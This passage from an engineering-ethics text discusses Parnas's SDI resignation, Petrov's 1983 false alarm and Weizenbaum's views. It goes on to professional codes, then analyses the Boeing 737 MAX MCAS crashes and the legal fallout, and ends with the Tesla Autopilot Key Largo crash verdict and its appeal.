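Parnas's article on professional responsibility bases its moral argument on three rules, summarised in teaching notes from Stanford University. Professionals are responsible for their own actions, they cannot ignore ethical standards, and they must make sure they are solving a real problem, not merely pleasing their superiors. The real problem was people's fear of nuclear weapons, and a shield that nobody trusted would not solve it. An engineer who believed this should therefore not accept money for building one. Leaving quietly was not enough either, because the public would go on paying for a false hope. Parnas told The New York Times that scientists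 and engineers had a duty to reply that they had "no technological magic" for the job.

The duty to speak is easier to defend than the duty to refuse the money. An adviser hired to say whether something can be done earns the fee just as honestly by answering no. Parnas could have stayed and written a dissenting report, but the panel had little room to conclude that the problems were unsolvable, because its task was to identify what researchers would have to solve before the country could deploy a defence. Parnas also noted that all the panel's members stood to profit if the programme continued. If he had stayed, his name would have made the project look more credible than he thought it was.

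Critics told the Los Angeles Times that Parnas had resigned too hastily, since the panel existed to explore problems and try to solve them. The criticism has some merit, because the panel met for 17 days that summer and developed its case for a looser design after hearing from contractors and other experts. However, his main objections concerned the enemy's behaviour and the lack of realistic tests, which more meetings would not have changed.

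A harder question is how confident an engineer must be that a project will fail before refusing to work on it. Plenty of valuable research is unlikely to succeed, and a rule against taking money for it would do a lot of damage. A scientist who tells a funder that a project has a one in a hundred chance of success deceives nobody by accepting the money. If Parnas was right, the SDI engineers acted wrongly because they let the public expect more from the project than they did themselves.

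Parnas refused only to work on the system or endorse it, unlike Wiener, who had withheld his paper from a missile engineer. Parnas gave his reasons to the officials in charge and to anyone else who wanted to read them.

### Good research and elected governments

Several people told Parnas that they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest, since Americans were willing to spend the money only because of the hope they had been offered. He also argued that it was wasteful because, in his experience, the Defense Department's research managers often did not understand what they were buying, and expensive reports went unread. He thought that teams of scientists and engineers should judge research on its merits, without a missile shield to justify it.

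The argument about waste is less convincing than the one about honesty. The Defense Department had also paid for early work on computer networks that led to the internet, so its research budget was hardly useless. But even excellent research would not justify obtaining the money under false pretences, and the SDI office could avoid that charge only by being candid about the odds of success. Its defence was that SDI was a research programme to find out what was possible. According to the 1985 White House pamphlet quoted by the Eastport Study Group, the research would enable a future president and Congress to decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything. This is a reasonable justification for research, but Reagan had promised much more.

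A related reply is that engineers should leave such decisions to elected governments. Cohen and Seitz, who had both served on the panel, answered its critics in *Star Wars Software* (1986) by saying that it "was not our charter to propose national policy". According to a paper published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), supporters of SDI also argued that the years of research would leave time for a full political debate. SDI's critics feared that a shield would speed up the arms race or tempt the Soviet Union to strike first, and software engineers have no special authority to settle whether it would.

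But an expert can defer to an elected government and still object in public. Voters and legislators cannot weigh a missile shield sensibly if the people who doubt it say so only in private. They remained free to ignore Parnas, and the programme continued. His resignation had more effect on the debate about software. Bowyer (2002) describes a teaching module on the ethics of safety-critical software, meant for courses such as software engineering. Its core is a 1985 debate organised by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, in which Parnas and Seitz took opposite sides. In 1987 the same organisation gave Parnas its Norbert Wiener Award, which he lists in his curriculum vitae.

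### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

People would have been too slow to run the SDI shield, but slowness and doubt can also prevent a disaster. On 26 September 1983, six months after Reagan's speech, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from a new network of Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. No missiles arrived, and investigators blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellites had registered as rocket exhaust.

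Petrov's reasoning was sound even if the system was usually right. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the satellites never missed a real attack, an alarm would mean only about a 1 per cent chance that one was under way. If just 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with as few missiles as the system reported, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. A computer could do the same calculation, but only if somebody had thought to include these considerations. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, so he could treat its report as a possible sign of a fault as well as of an attack.

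It is disputed whether Petrov saved the world, as popular accounts say. He had no authority to launch missiles, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither side would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Those who think the danger was real reply that relations were very tense, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and that the leadership would have had only minutes to decide. Much of the story also depends on what Petrov said years later, and by his own account he was far from certain that the alarm was false.

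Doubt would have been much less useful if the attack had been real. Petrov's superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation, but a missile defence that waited might have missed the whole boost phase. People can therefore be more useful in deciding whether a war has begun than in aiming the weapons. The Eastport Study Group similarly noted that using SDI's sensors for warning did not imply an automatic response and could even give people more time to decide.

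### Weizenbaum and tasks that computers should not do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions, and it disturbed him that users confided in it. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement that people acquire by living human lives. He thought psychotherapy and the work of a judge required such judgement.

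Better software could have removed Parnas's objection to SDI, but not Weizenbaum's objection to a computer judge. Weizenbaum's principle, though, gives little reason to object to a machine that aims at an unmanned missile, since aiming requires no sympathy or wisdom. It applies much better to the decision to start a nuclear war.

McCarthy, who later argued with Parnas, wrote a hostile review of the book. Weizenbaum's principle can harm the people it is meant to protect. If a program sentenced defendants more fairly than judges did, refusing to use it would mean longer prison terms for some of them. Weizenbaum's best reply is that a defendant is entitled to a decision by someone who can understand his life and answer to him for the result. That seems right for a criminal sentence, but less so for reading an X-ray, where most patients mainly want a correct diagnosis. Petrov's case does not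 settle the question, because he was useful mostly for his knowledge of the system, which a better machine might also have.

### What the professional codes require

Much of Parnas's position now appears in professional codes. The ACM, the largest society for computing professionals, adopted its current code in 2018. The code requires members to avoid harm, which includes thinking carefully about how a system may affect people, and to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. If leaders do not act, whistleblowing may be necessary, but members should first assess the situation carefully because misguided reports can also do harm. The code does not prohibit weapons work, but those responsible for a system must make sure that any intended harm is ethically justified. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its creators must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in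 use, or not deploy it. SDI's software would have been hard to deploy under that rule, since nobody could have observed it in use before the war it was meant for.

The code of the IEEE, an engineering society, requires members to put public safety first, promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, and be honest and realistic in their claims. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society share a code for software engineers. Gotterbarn and Miller write in *The Public Is the Priority* that this code encourages engineers to resist pressure to act unethically. If engineers think a project is likely to fail, the code requires them to collect evidence and promptly tell the client or employer. Parnas did roughly this in his letter and essays.

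These duties go further than the law, which often lags behind technology, as the Online Ethics Center's *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* points out. But the codes apply only to members. The ACM and the IEEE can investigate a complaint and expel the person responsible, but an expelled member can usually keep working, because in most places writing software requires no licence or membership. Nor can the codes protect a member whose employer fires him for reporting a danger, although whistleblower laws sometimes can. ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, a member's personal account, says that the IEEE's board began withdrawing its support for engineers in ethical disputes in about 1998, and suggests that members who were managers were largely responsible for the change.

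## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–2019

David Parnas had argued that nobody could trust missile-defence software whose first realistic test would be a war. Boeing, by contrast, had years to test the 737 MAX in simulators and in the air. The passenger jet entered service in May 2017, but two still crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, one faulty sensor caused a new automatic function to repeatedly push the nose down. The software did what its designers had specified, and their worst mistakes concerned the pilots who would have to deal with it.

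### MCAS and its sensor

The 737 dates from the 1960s. In 2011 Boeing decided to give it more economical engines to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some conditions the engines made the nose tend to rise when it was already high. A rising nose can increase the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

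Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to reduce this tendency. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how it worked. A small vane on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack. If the reading passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with a switch on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again.

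This is a feedback loop, and with a working sensor it corrects itself, because lowering the nose lowers the reading. If the sensor is stuck on a high reading, lowering the nose doesn't change the reading, so MCAS keeps lowering it. A thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 5 degrees would overheat a house in the same way. The MAX had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

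Boeing originally meant MCAS for high speeds and limited it to tilting the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation. If the pilots reverse 1.5 of those 2.5 degrees each time, then after three activations the stabiliser is 3 degrees further towards nose-down than at the start, even though they have responded every time.

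Boeing knew of a safer design. Its KC-46 tanker for the US Air Force has a function also called MCAS that compares readings from two sensors.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

The day before the first crash, a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air replaced the left sensor on one of its MAX aircraft. The replacement read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS began pushing the nose down. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat realised what was happening and told the crew to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The crew landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention the switches.

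The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning, 29 October 2018, as Lion Air flight 610, with 189 people on board. As it took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew reversed the movement, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and the pushing stopped. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but only partly in the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. A diver later died while searching for bodies.

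On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, its left sensor gave an angle of 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed it. He fully countered a second activation, and the crew then used the cutout switches, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had advised after the first crash.

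This stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns to hold the aircraft level. With the motor disconnected, they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, which is very hard at high speed. The flight recorder suggests that they reconnected the motor about half a minute before the crash. They made two brief nose-up corrections, and five seconds later MCAS activated again. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

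### Four seconds or ten

In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to respond to a fault like this within four seconds. But in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, its customers or their pilots about it, and the rules did not require it to.

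One test pilot's slow response does not show how most pilots would behave, and the test took place before Boeing made MCAS more powerful. But a test pilot is likely to be better prepared for a fault than an airline pilot who has never heard of MCAS. Quick responses from most crews would also be little reassurance if the slowest crews lost everyone on board.

Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic", because it expected the crew to deal with it. This classification affected how much protection the design needed, because under FAA guidance a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had accepted that some crews would respond too late, it could hardly have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

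Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator, but the tests left out the alarms. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, without simulating the faulty sensor that might activate MCAS. In a real flight, that sensor would also make the control column shake and bring up warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect pilots. The crew that survived the first Lion Air flight had worked through three checklists.

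The timing condition behind Wiener's argument includes the time a crew needs to understand the problem, and the alarms mainly lengthened that step. If noticing, deciding and acting take two seconds in total, a crew that understands the fault in another two seconds responds in four, which meets the FAA's expectation. A crew that needs nine seconds to sort through the alarms takes eleven.

The fault was also hard to recognise. Boeing expected pilots to treat it as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had memorised a procedure, but Boeing described a runaway as continuous movement. When the pilots used the switch on the control wheel, MCAS stopped and then started again. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped the automatic movement, but Boeing had disabled this feature for MCAS. Like the staff at Knight Capital, the pilots had a working cutoff switch but lacked the information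 they needed to know that they should use it.

Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. He added that the NTSB's report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

### The price of simulator training

Before the first crash, Boeing did not tell airline pilots that MCAS existed. In June 2013, its employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

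Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short. Under a 2011 contract, it had to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. The chief project engineer called avoiding simulator training a "design objective".

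In 2013 a Boeing engineer suggested adding a computed estimate of airspeed as a check on the sensors. Managers refused because of the cost and because the change might have led to simulator training for pilots. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard, but more than 80 per cent of the aircraft lacked a working one because Boeing's supplier had linked it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020, and kept delivering the aircraft without telling its customers. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, so a working alert might not have saved either flight, but it could have pointed Lion Air's mechanics to the faulty sensor.

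There was a reasonable case for limiting retraining. Some pilots fly both versions of the 737, and they are less likely to make mistakes if the two handle alike. MCAS was partly meant to achieve this. The risk of mistakes is a reason to make the aircraft similar, but it does not justify keeping quiet about MCAS or about what would happen if it failed.

### The regulator's estimate

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It described what crews might experience if a sensor gave a false reading and instructed them to use the cutout switches and leave the switches in the cutout position. The directive did not name MCAS, but Boeing told airlines about the function a few days later. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

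In the weeks after the crash, the FAA also estimated that if nobody corrected the design, a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. Over 30 to 45 years, that is one accident every two or three years.

The decision to keep flying looks less reckless if one considers only the risk during the months Boeing needed for the correction. At the estimated accident rate, a full fleet would have had an 11 to 17 per cent chance of another accident in the 132 days between the two crashes. Fewer than 400 aircraft were in service, which reduces the chance to roughly 1 per cent. That is still high for a danger the regulator already knew about, and the figure depends on the estimate being right.

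Peter DeFazio, the congressman who led the House investigation, said the estimate assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. Yet one of the two crews then known to have faced the fault had already lost its aircraft. After the Ethiopian crash, two of three had. If only one crew in 100 fails, the probability that at least two out of three do so is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

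or about 3 in 10,000. Three flights are a tiny sample, and two of them involved the same aircraft and sensor. But the last crew had the benefit of the directive and still crashed, so the FAA was almost certainly too optimistic about pilots.

### Were the passengers an externality?

If Boeing did not count the risk to passengers, that risk was an externality. It resembled factory smoke more than lost wages because it was a physical danger, not a change in prices. But unlike the factory's neighbours, the passengers were customers, at least of the airlines. In principle, travellers who know that an aircraft is dangerous can avoid it or demand a lower fare, and the airlines can then demand a lower price or a safer design from the manufacturer.

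None of that can happen if the risk is hidden. Passengers could not have known about MCAS when even the pilots did not, so fares could not reflect the danger. The label therefore fits the risk well at the time Boeing made its decisions. Boeing later bore much of the cost. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, and the company's direct losses were roughly $20 billion. If Boeing had foreseen this, it would have had a purely selfish reason to make the aircraft safer.

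A rough comparison shows how much it left out. At the time, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at around $10 million. By that measure, the 2,900 deaths in the FAA's estimate would have cost $29 billion, more than 70 times the most that Boeing stood to owe Southwest. Other airlines would also have had to pay for training, but that seems very unlikely to close the gap.

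Boeing was organised in a way that made it likely that nobody would do this calculation, so we need not suppose that a manager did it and chose the money.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum drew on the overdoses caused by the Therac-25 radiation machine to describe four barriers to holding people accountable for computer systems. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) restate them as many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25* uses the overdoses to teach the four barriers.

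#### Many hands

The problem of many hands can arise when many people contribute to a harm. Outsiders may be unable to find out who did what. Even when they can, no individual may seem to have had enough knowledge or control to deserve much blame. The House investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records, which largely solved the first problem at Boeing but not the second.

The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. The table lists them with others who had some of the relevant information.

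| Who | What they knew | What they did not know or do |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's test pilots | In 2012, one of them had needed more than ten seconds to respond | In 2016, test pilots dismissed a representative's concerns about false readings |
| Authorised representatives | At least four knew about the ten-second result, and one had asked about the reliance on a single sensor | They did not tell the FAA |
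| Michael Teal, chief project engineer | He approved the more powerful MCAS | He said he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds |
| FAA officials who approved the manual | Boeing wanted to leave MCAS out | They did not know that Boeing had made it more powerful |
| Airline pilots | They knew how to deal with a runaway stabiliser | They did not know that MCAS existed |

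Teal told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. He said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

A chief engineer of a large aircraft has to trust other people's work, so his ignorance partly excuses him, but not completely. MCAS could move the stabiliser without a command from the pilot, and an engineer who approves such a function should ask what happens when its sensor fails. More senior managers are also responsible for a structure that let someone approve a design without being in charge of the people who understood it.

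A person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. If four representatives each knew about the test result and any one of them could have told the FAA, each had as much reason to do so as if he had been the only one. The others' silence may make his own easier to understand, but it does not lessen his duty. What each deserves depends on what he knew and how free he was to act. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", which counts in favour of some of them and against their managers.

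#### Bugs accepted as normal

Programmers sometimes excuse an error by pointing out that all large programs have errors. This is true, and Parnas relied on it, but it only excuses errors that reasonable care would not have caught. The excuse applies poorly to MCAS because the code followed Boeing's specification, and the flaw was in the specification.

After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. The colleague had foreseen roughly what happened in both crashes but treated it as an ordinary defect, presumably because he too expected pilots to deal with it in time.

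The alert did not work because of an ordinary software bug. Boeing blamed its supplier, but Boeing had tested the software itself in 2015 and missed the problem. When it later discovered the bug, it decided to wait three years to fix it.

#### Blaming the computer

The common claim that MCAS brought down the two aircraft is mostly right about the cause, but it can obscure the role of the engineers who specified the function, including its dependence on one sensor, and of the managers and officials who approved it.

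Boeing and its defenders more often blamed the pilots, and drivers who rely on automation can be blamed in the same way, as the next case shows. The FAA's excuse was that it had followed its process, but the agency had decided how much work to delegate to Boeing, and it didn't ask enough about a function that could move the stabiliser by itself.

#### Ownership without liability

Many software companies keep ownership of a program while using its licence to disclaim responsibility for harm it causes. This barrier was the weakest in Boeing's case, because an aircraft manufacturer cannot escape liability to dead passengers with a disclaimer in a manual. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages in return. In one of the cases that followed, a federal jury awarded $29 million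 to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. But such compensation comes from the company and its insurers, and costs the people who made the decisions little or nothing.

### Boeing's defence and the airlines' share

Boeing argued that it had followed the rules. The argument has some force, because the NTSB confirmed that the company's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and Boeing said that it made the same assumptions for all its aircraft. But the ten-second result gave Boeing a reason to doubt those assumptions in this case, and the FAA did not have that information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw the two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the regulations were at fault. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and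 its tone is often harsh, but many of its main findings come from Boeing's own emails and presentations.

Boeing's other defence was that pilots already had a procedure that would stop MCAS. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight had used the cutout switches and survived, but only with the help of a third pilot. Two other trained crews, without such help, did not solve the problem in time.

The airlines made mistakes. Lion Air's mechanic gave investigators photographs of a different aircraft as evidence that he had installed the sensor properly, and the captain's incomplete report left the next crew without vital information. The FAA later closed the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the sensor. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew left the engines at take-off power, which made the aircraft faster and the wheel harder to turn, and they apparently reconnected the motor despite the directive.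 When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, American investigators said it should have acknowledged that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by handling the emergency properly.

Pilot inexperience is a less convincing explanation. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that designers should not build aircraft with "inadvertent traps" and expect pilots to compensate.

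The pilots and airlines therefore contributed to the deaths, but this does not reduce Boeing's responsibility much. The crews had a few minutes, amid several alarms, to deal with a function that Boeing had at first hidden from them and later only briefly described. Boeing had years to make the function safe, and could draw on its own test results and the second sensor on every aircraft. It also sold the MAX to airlines around the world, so it had to expect some crews to be tired, badly trained or slow. Regulators let the aircraft return only after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each genuine high reading. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots.

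### Who was held to account

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid $2.5 billion and met certain conditions for three years. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, more than three times the $500 million for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a fine.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial. He had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual, and prosecutors accused him of deceiving the agency. In November 2016, after MCAS behaved alarmingly in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas took less than two hours to acquit him on all counts.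 The acquittal means only that prosecutors failed to prove fraud, so it does not settle whether he acted wrongly. Forkner did not design MCAS, so even a conviction would have left most of the important decisions unexamined.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, lost his job in December 2019. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. Neither admitted the charges.

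In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor, who had earlier suggested that Boeing's crime might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history, rejected the terms of the plea. In May 2025, under President Trump, the Justice Department stopped asking for a guilty plea. Boeing instead agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) divides this into $444.5 million for the families, a $243.6 million fine, and $455 million for Boeing's own safety, quality and compliance work.

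O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability", but that he had no power to block it merely because he disagreed. Families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. A federal appeals court ruled against them unanimously on 31 March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026), so the dismissal stands.

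Prosecutors defended the deal by saying a jury might have acquitted Boeing, a reasonable worry after Forkner's acquittal. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families supported the agreement. Yamat reports in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* that Paul Njoroge, whose wife, three children and mother-in-law died on the Ethiopian flight, saw no "meaningful accountability without a trial". A trial would have had one advantage over any payment, because Boeing's engineers and managers might have had to explain their decisions under oath in front of the families.

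## Drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot

Boeing expected too much of trained pilots, but carmakers sell automated control to anyone with a driving licence, usually without any training. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

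Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Neither Benavides Leon nor Angulo had chosen the car or had any say in how it worked, so the danger it posed to them was an externality.

### What the driver and the car did

Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusted the car's speed to traffic with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Engineers call this a Level 2 system, which means it can steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists the facts that both sides accepted.

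On that road, the cruise control would not go above 45 miles an hour. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, and Autosteer kept working. About 66 seconds before the crash, a message on the dashboard warned him that the cruise control would not brake. The car later detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself down 1.65 seconds before the impact and displayed an alert, but McGee was looking at the floor.

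An attentive driver would have had plenty of time to stop. The intersection was visible from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), which the car covered in 11 seconds. If the brakes could reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second, it needed 48 metres to stop, so the driver could have waited nine seconds before braking. When Autopilot shut down, the Tahoe was about 46 metres away, so even instant braking would not quite have prevented a collision.

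McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. He also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected it to stop for a parked car. These statements are compatible, since a person can know that he is in charge and still expect the system to help.

Tesla had reason to know how McGee drove. When a driver ignored too many warnings to pay attention, Autopilot issued a "strikeout", which disabled it for the rest of the trip. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got round them by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, which made Autopilot available again. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

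### The alleged faults and Tesla's defence

The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla said in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could switch it on along an unlit two-lane road where people often walked. Tesla replied that under the industry's guidance for Level 2 systems, the driver decides where to use them. But General Motors already sold a similar system, Super Cruise, that worked only on roads the company had approved.

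The experts also thought Tesla monitored drivers badly. The car measured drivers' attention by whether they had their hands on the wheel, and McGee had one hand on the wheel while he searched for his phone with the other. A camera that tracked the driver's face, like the one in Super Cruise, would have been a stricter test.

Their third complaint was that the car should have warned McGee or braked once it detected the obstacles. This was the weakest, because Moore never conclusively said the emergency brakes should have come on. Tesla said it had designed them for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that more sensitive brakes might react to obstacles that are not there and cause a rear-end collision. Tesla's expert tested other 2019 cars at night against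 a Tahoe parked broadside, and Tesla said none of them could have avoided the crash. But he ran the tests with driver assistance switched off, because Tesla held that McGee had overridden it.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that no car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" It also pointed out that no car in 2019 had every feature the experts wanted. This second point is a poor reply to the complaints about roads and monitoring, since each feature could have helped without the others.

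Tesla had a stronger argument that Autopilot may have made no difference. Drivers without it also dropped phones and ran that stop sign, and Cummings conceded that she could only speculate about what McGee would have done in an ordinary car. But most drivers would hesitate to search the floor if the car were not steering itself. Judge Beth Bloom held that a crash can have more than one substantial cause, and left the question to the jury.

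According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, both sides accepted that McGee could have done more than Tesla to prevent the collision during the final five seconds. But over the previous three months, Tesla could have made a crash less likely by suspending his access to Autopilot.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that jurors accepted the complaints about road limits and driver monitoring. They put the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share of the compensation was therefore

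0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.57 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others, for a total of $242.57 million. The remaining $86.43 million of the losses was McGee's share, but he had settled a separate lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025).

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In September the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety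 (Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026)). The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported Tesla's latest request to throw out the verdict.

Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million of losses, which would allow up to $387 million, more than the $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla and the Chamber argue that only Tesla's share of the losses should be tripled. They also argue that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to about the same amount as that share. Tesla also wants the losses reduced to $69 million. The table shows what Tesla would pay in each case, in millions of dollars.

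| Outcome on appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| The court caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| The court limits them to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| It also reduces the losses to $69 million | 22.77 | 22.77 | 45.54 |
| It removes punitive damages only | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |
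| Tesla wins on liability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

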